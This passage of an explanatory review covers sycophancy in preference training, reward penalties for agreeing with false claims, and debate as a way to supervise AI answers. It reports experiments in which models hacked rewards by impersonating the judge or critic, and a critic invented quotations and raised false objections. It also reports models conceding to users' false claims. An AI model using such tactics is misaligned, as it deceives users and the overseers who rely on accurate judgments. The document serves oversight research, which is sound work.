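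Reweighting has a serious weakness, because it strengthens whatever preference the raters showed in those cases, even a wrong one. Chatbot Arena voters tended to side with users who made invalid moral claims, so giving these votes more weight would increase the reward for agreement. Giving more weight to high-stakes conversations has the same problem. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. A developer has to find out which way the raters leaned before deciding which votes to give more weight, and the data needs new judgments where they leaned the wrong way.

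### Penalising agreement with false claims

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that leaves the ratings alone and changes the reward. On prompts where the user's view is false, training uses

corrected reward = r − λ × A

where A is 1 if the answer endorses the user's view and 0 if it does not. The size of the penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

Here β is the optimisation pressure, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its other answers. If ordinary training would make the model endorse the false view more often, the penalty brings the rate back exactly to the starting model's level. Otherwise λ is zero. The resulting policy is the closest, by KL divergence, to the result of ordinary training among all policies that endorse the false view no more often than the starting model, so it keeps as much as possible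 of what the model learned from the reward.

In the church-window example, where the flowing-glass answer scores one point higher and β is 1, a penalty λ of 1 keeps the false answer at its original 30%. The calculation is less obvious when rewards vary. Suppose every correction earns 1, nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0, and the tenth earns 3. At a β of 0.5, no penalty is needed to stop agreeing answers from becoming more common. At a β of 2, the required penalty is 0.86, even though agreeing answers earn less on average.

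Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps endorsement at its starting level on average. Using either version requires knowing that the user is wrong and having a reliable detector of agreement. Agreement can be hard to detect because users often imply a view without stating it, and an answer can support the view by selecting facts that fit. Training against an imperfect detector pushes the policy toward endorsements that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

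Even a perfect detector would leave persuasive errors alone. Suppose the user believes that glass flows and the model has three possible answers, one of them a false story of its own. With β at 2, invented rewards give these shares:

| Answer | Reward | Starting share | After ordinary training | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass flows (agrees, wrong) | 1.0 | 30% | 38% | 30% |
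| Glaziers fitted uneven panes (disagrees, right) | 0.5 | 60% | 28% | 31% |
| Rain wore the tops thin (disagrees, wrong) | 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 39% |

The penalty takes 8 points from the answer that agrees with the user and divides them between the other two in proportion to the shares they would have had without it. Of those two, the false answer is more convincing, so it gains more than the true one. The penalty does not apply when the user is right and the model argues for a mistake.

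### Rewards that a machine can check

If a known answer, a test suite or a proof checker decides the reward and never errs, expected reward equals accuracy, so the model gains nothing by persuading or conceding. Shapira and colleagues call any remaining bias towards agreement in such a reward a specification failure, meaning that someone wrote the wrong check. In preference training, by contrast, the same bias may accurately reflect what raters like.

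*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives a sense of how much checking answers against known ones helps. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3% when the reward compared its final answer with the known one, and at 72.6% when a weaker Gemini model judged its solutions without the known answers. Because the check covered only the final answer, a solution with faulty reasoning could still earn full reward. The reward from checking answers also dropped more from training problems to new ones than the judge's reward did, which the researchers cannot yet explain.

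Checks also have limits. Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement matches the question someone asked. Many tasks have no such check. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues mention summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Disputes over personal advice usually have no such check either.

A model that has learned to be correct may still handle disagreement badly. OLMo, for example, gave in to pushback more often after the training stage that used checkable rewards. Rewarding a model's first answer does not teach it how to respond when a user objects. It also does not teach the model to explain itself, as Wen and colleagues found in their control run on the reading task.

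### Rewarding the winner of an argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise answers that a judge cannot check alone. Two copies of a model take opposite sides of a question and exchange arguments for a fixed number of rounds. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The method deliberately rewards persuasion, but it also gives each side a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

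The case for debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. They should be, because a false argument contains a false step somewhere, and the opponent can keep narrowing the dispute until it reaches something the judge can check. If one debater says that old window panes have sagged, the other can reply that some are thickest at the top, which a judge who knows nothing about glass could check with a ruler. If disputes can generally be narrowed this way, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

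A simple model shows why an opponent changes the incentive. Suppose a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge's log-odds of accepting the answer are k + 0.5 if it is right and k − 0.5 if it is wrong, where k is the adviser's skill. In a debate between two equally skilled advisers, the judge's log-odds of choosing the right side are the difference between these two values, which is 1 for any k.

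| Skill (k) | Adviser's right answers accepted | Adviser's wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy with the adviser | Judge's accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 62% | 73% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% | 55% | 73% |
| 4 | 99% | 97% | 51% | 73% |

As the adviser becomes more skilled, the judge accepts almost everything the adviser says, so whether it is true matters less. In the debate, two equally skilled sides cancel out each other's skill, so the side that is right keeps its advantage. This doesn't work if one side is more skilled, or if skill helps liars more than truth-tellers.

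An argument between a model and its user is not a debate in this sense, even if it lasts for many turns, because the user is both the opponent and the judge. Once the model has convinced the user, nobody is left to object, so the model has the same incentive as the single adviser.

### Judges with one adviser and judges with two debaters

Early tests used models with no special training in debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

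| Judges | Accuracy with no help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. With advisers, this lowered the judge's accuracy, as in the simple model, because it improved their wrong arguments more than their right ones. It raised accuracy in debates because it increased the advantage of arguing for the truth.

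A single adviser can also mislead by leaving out evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which many human judges made mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent would have a reason to quote the missing passage.

The story questions suit debate unusually well because the debaters can quote a text the judge lacks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. On all nine, language model judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Compared with judges who answered alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked, but it brought little or no benefit on other tasks. Judges who could read the text did best without any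 debate.

In another part of the study, the adviser chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a chatbot works. The judge found wrong choices about as convincing as right ones. In the approval equation, t then equals f, so accuracy earns no extra reward. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who, unlike those above, had an opinion to defend. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and recorded what the judges believed before and after reading an argument written by Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose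 from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single adviser.

This is the most relevant human test for disagreements with raters, but the evidence for debate over a single adviser is weaker than those figures suggest. The debate group started below chance, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply roughly 90 judgments in one condition and 80 in the other, so a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be luck. The researchers also asked some people about a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

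Combining several people's weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Results for language model judges were mixed. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. When several similar AI judges discussed a case, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one, so discussion among judges can repeat the problem that debate is supposed to solve.

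### Training models on the outcome of debates

Judges' accuracy in a single debate shows little about what a model learns from thousands of debates. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first significant gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters, again on questions about stories. In 2026, researchers turned to the more important question of whether such training improves the model's own answers.

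Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had one model play two roles, "Alice", who solved a mathematics problem, and "Bob", who criticised the solution. A weaker judge, which stayed the same throughout, gave eight verdicts. If six favoured Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
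|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on Alice's solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between using the judge's verdict alone and using the known answers. The larger benefit came later in training. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice learned to write in an authoritative tone and to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, these tricks did not become common and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters most where no answer key exists, because the developer cannot tell when to stop training.

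Showing the judge a second answer did not have the same effect. When the judge compared two separately written solutions, as in ordinary preference training, the policy learned to exploit the judge even faster than when it submitted one solution at a time. Both solutions were written to win the judge's approval, and neither pointed out the other's errors.

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) also found that a critic helps. The research group drew many solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selected those that a weaker judge scored highest, as a substitute for training that takes less compute. On programming problems, selecting for the judge's approval alone made the chosen solutions less accurate, but adding a critic reversed this. Selecting the most effective critiques as well brought no detectable further gain, perhaps because the experiment covered only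 28 questions and used mild selection. A round of rebuttal helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

### Where an opponent does not help

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the critic, Bob, wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training leads to this unless developers restrict the players. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left Bob little room to explain a subtle error.

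Bob also had no incentive to be honest about good solutions. One version of the instructions told Bob to confirm correct work, and early in training Bob often did. But every approval of Alice lowered Bob's reward, so Bob stopped and learned to raise trivial objections to the wording of the problem. Against a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply recovered most of the lost accuracy, though Alice's replies used capital letters and accusations. In similar work by Wells and colleagues, the model's solutions improved even as the critic's false objections fooled the judge more often. A developer might accept that to get correct solutions, but not if the arguments also had to be truthful.

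The researchers also used the known answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but progress was slow. Bob could learn to recognise which solutions were right, so the difficulty was convincing the judge.

An opponent helps little when the judge cannot check either side's claims. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story. Some arguments are also too complicated for the judge to follow, even if every step is available. A variant called prover–estimator debate is meant to handle such arguments, but *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) still reports misaligned incentives after language models were trained on it with rewards that closely followed the theory. Questions of value or taste may be harder still, since no agreed fact can settle them.

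Two copies of one model may also share a misconception, such as that glass flows. If they do, neither will produce the argument that would correct the judge. A critic rewarded for objecting may still attack the answer, but on the wrong grounds.

Finally, the opponent is usually absent once training ends. A user who asks about church windows gets one model's answer, with no opponent to dispute it. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, the same network learned both to solve problems and to bluff a weak judge, and the researchers did not test how it behaves when it disagrees with a person. They list sycophancy and persuasion among the things future work on debate training should measure.
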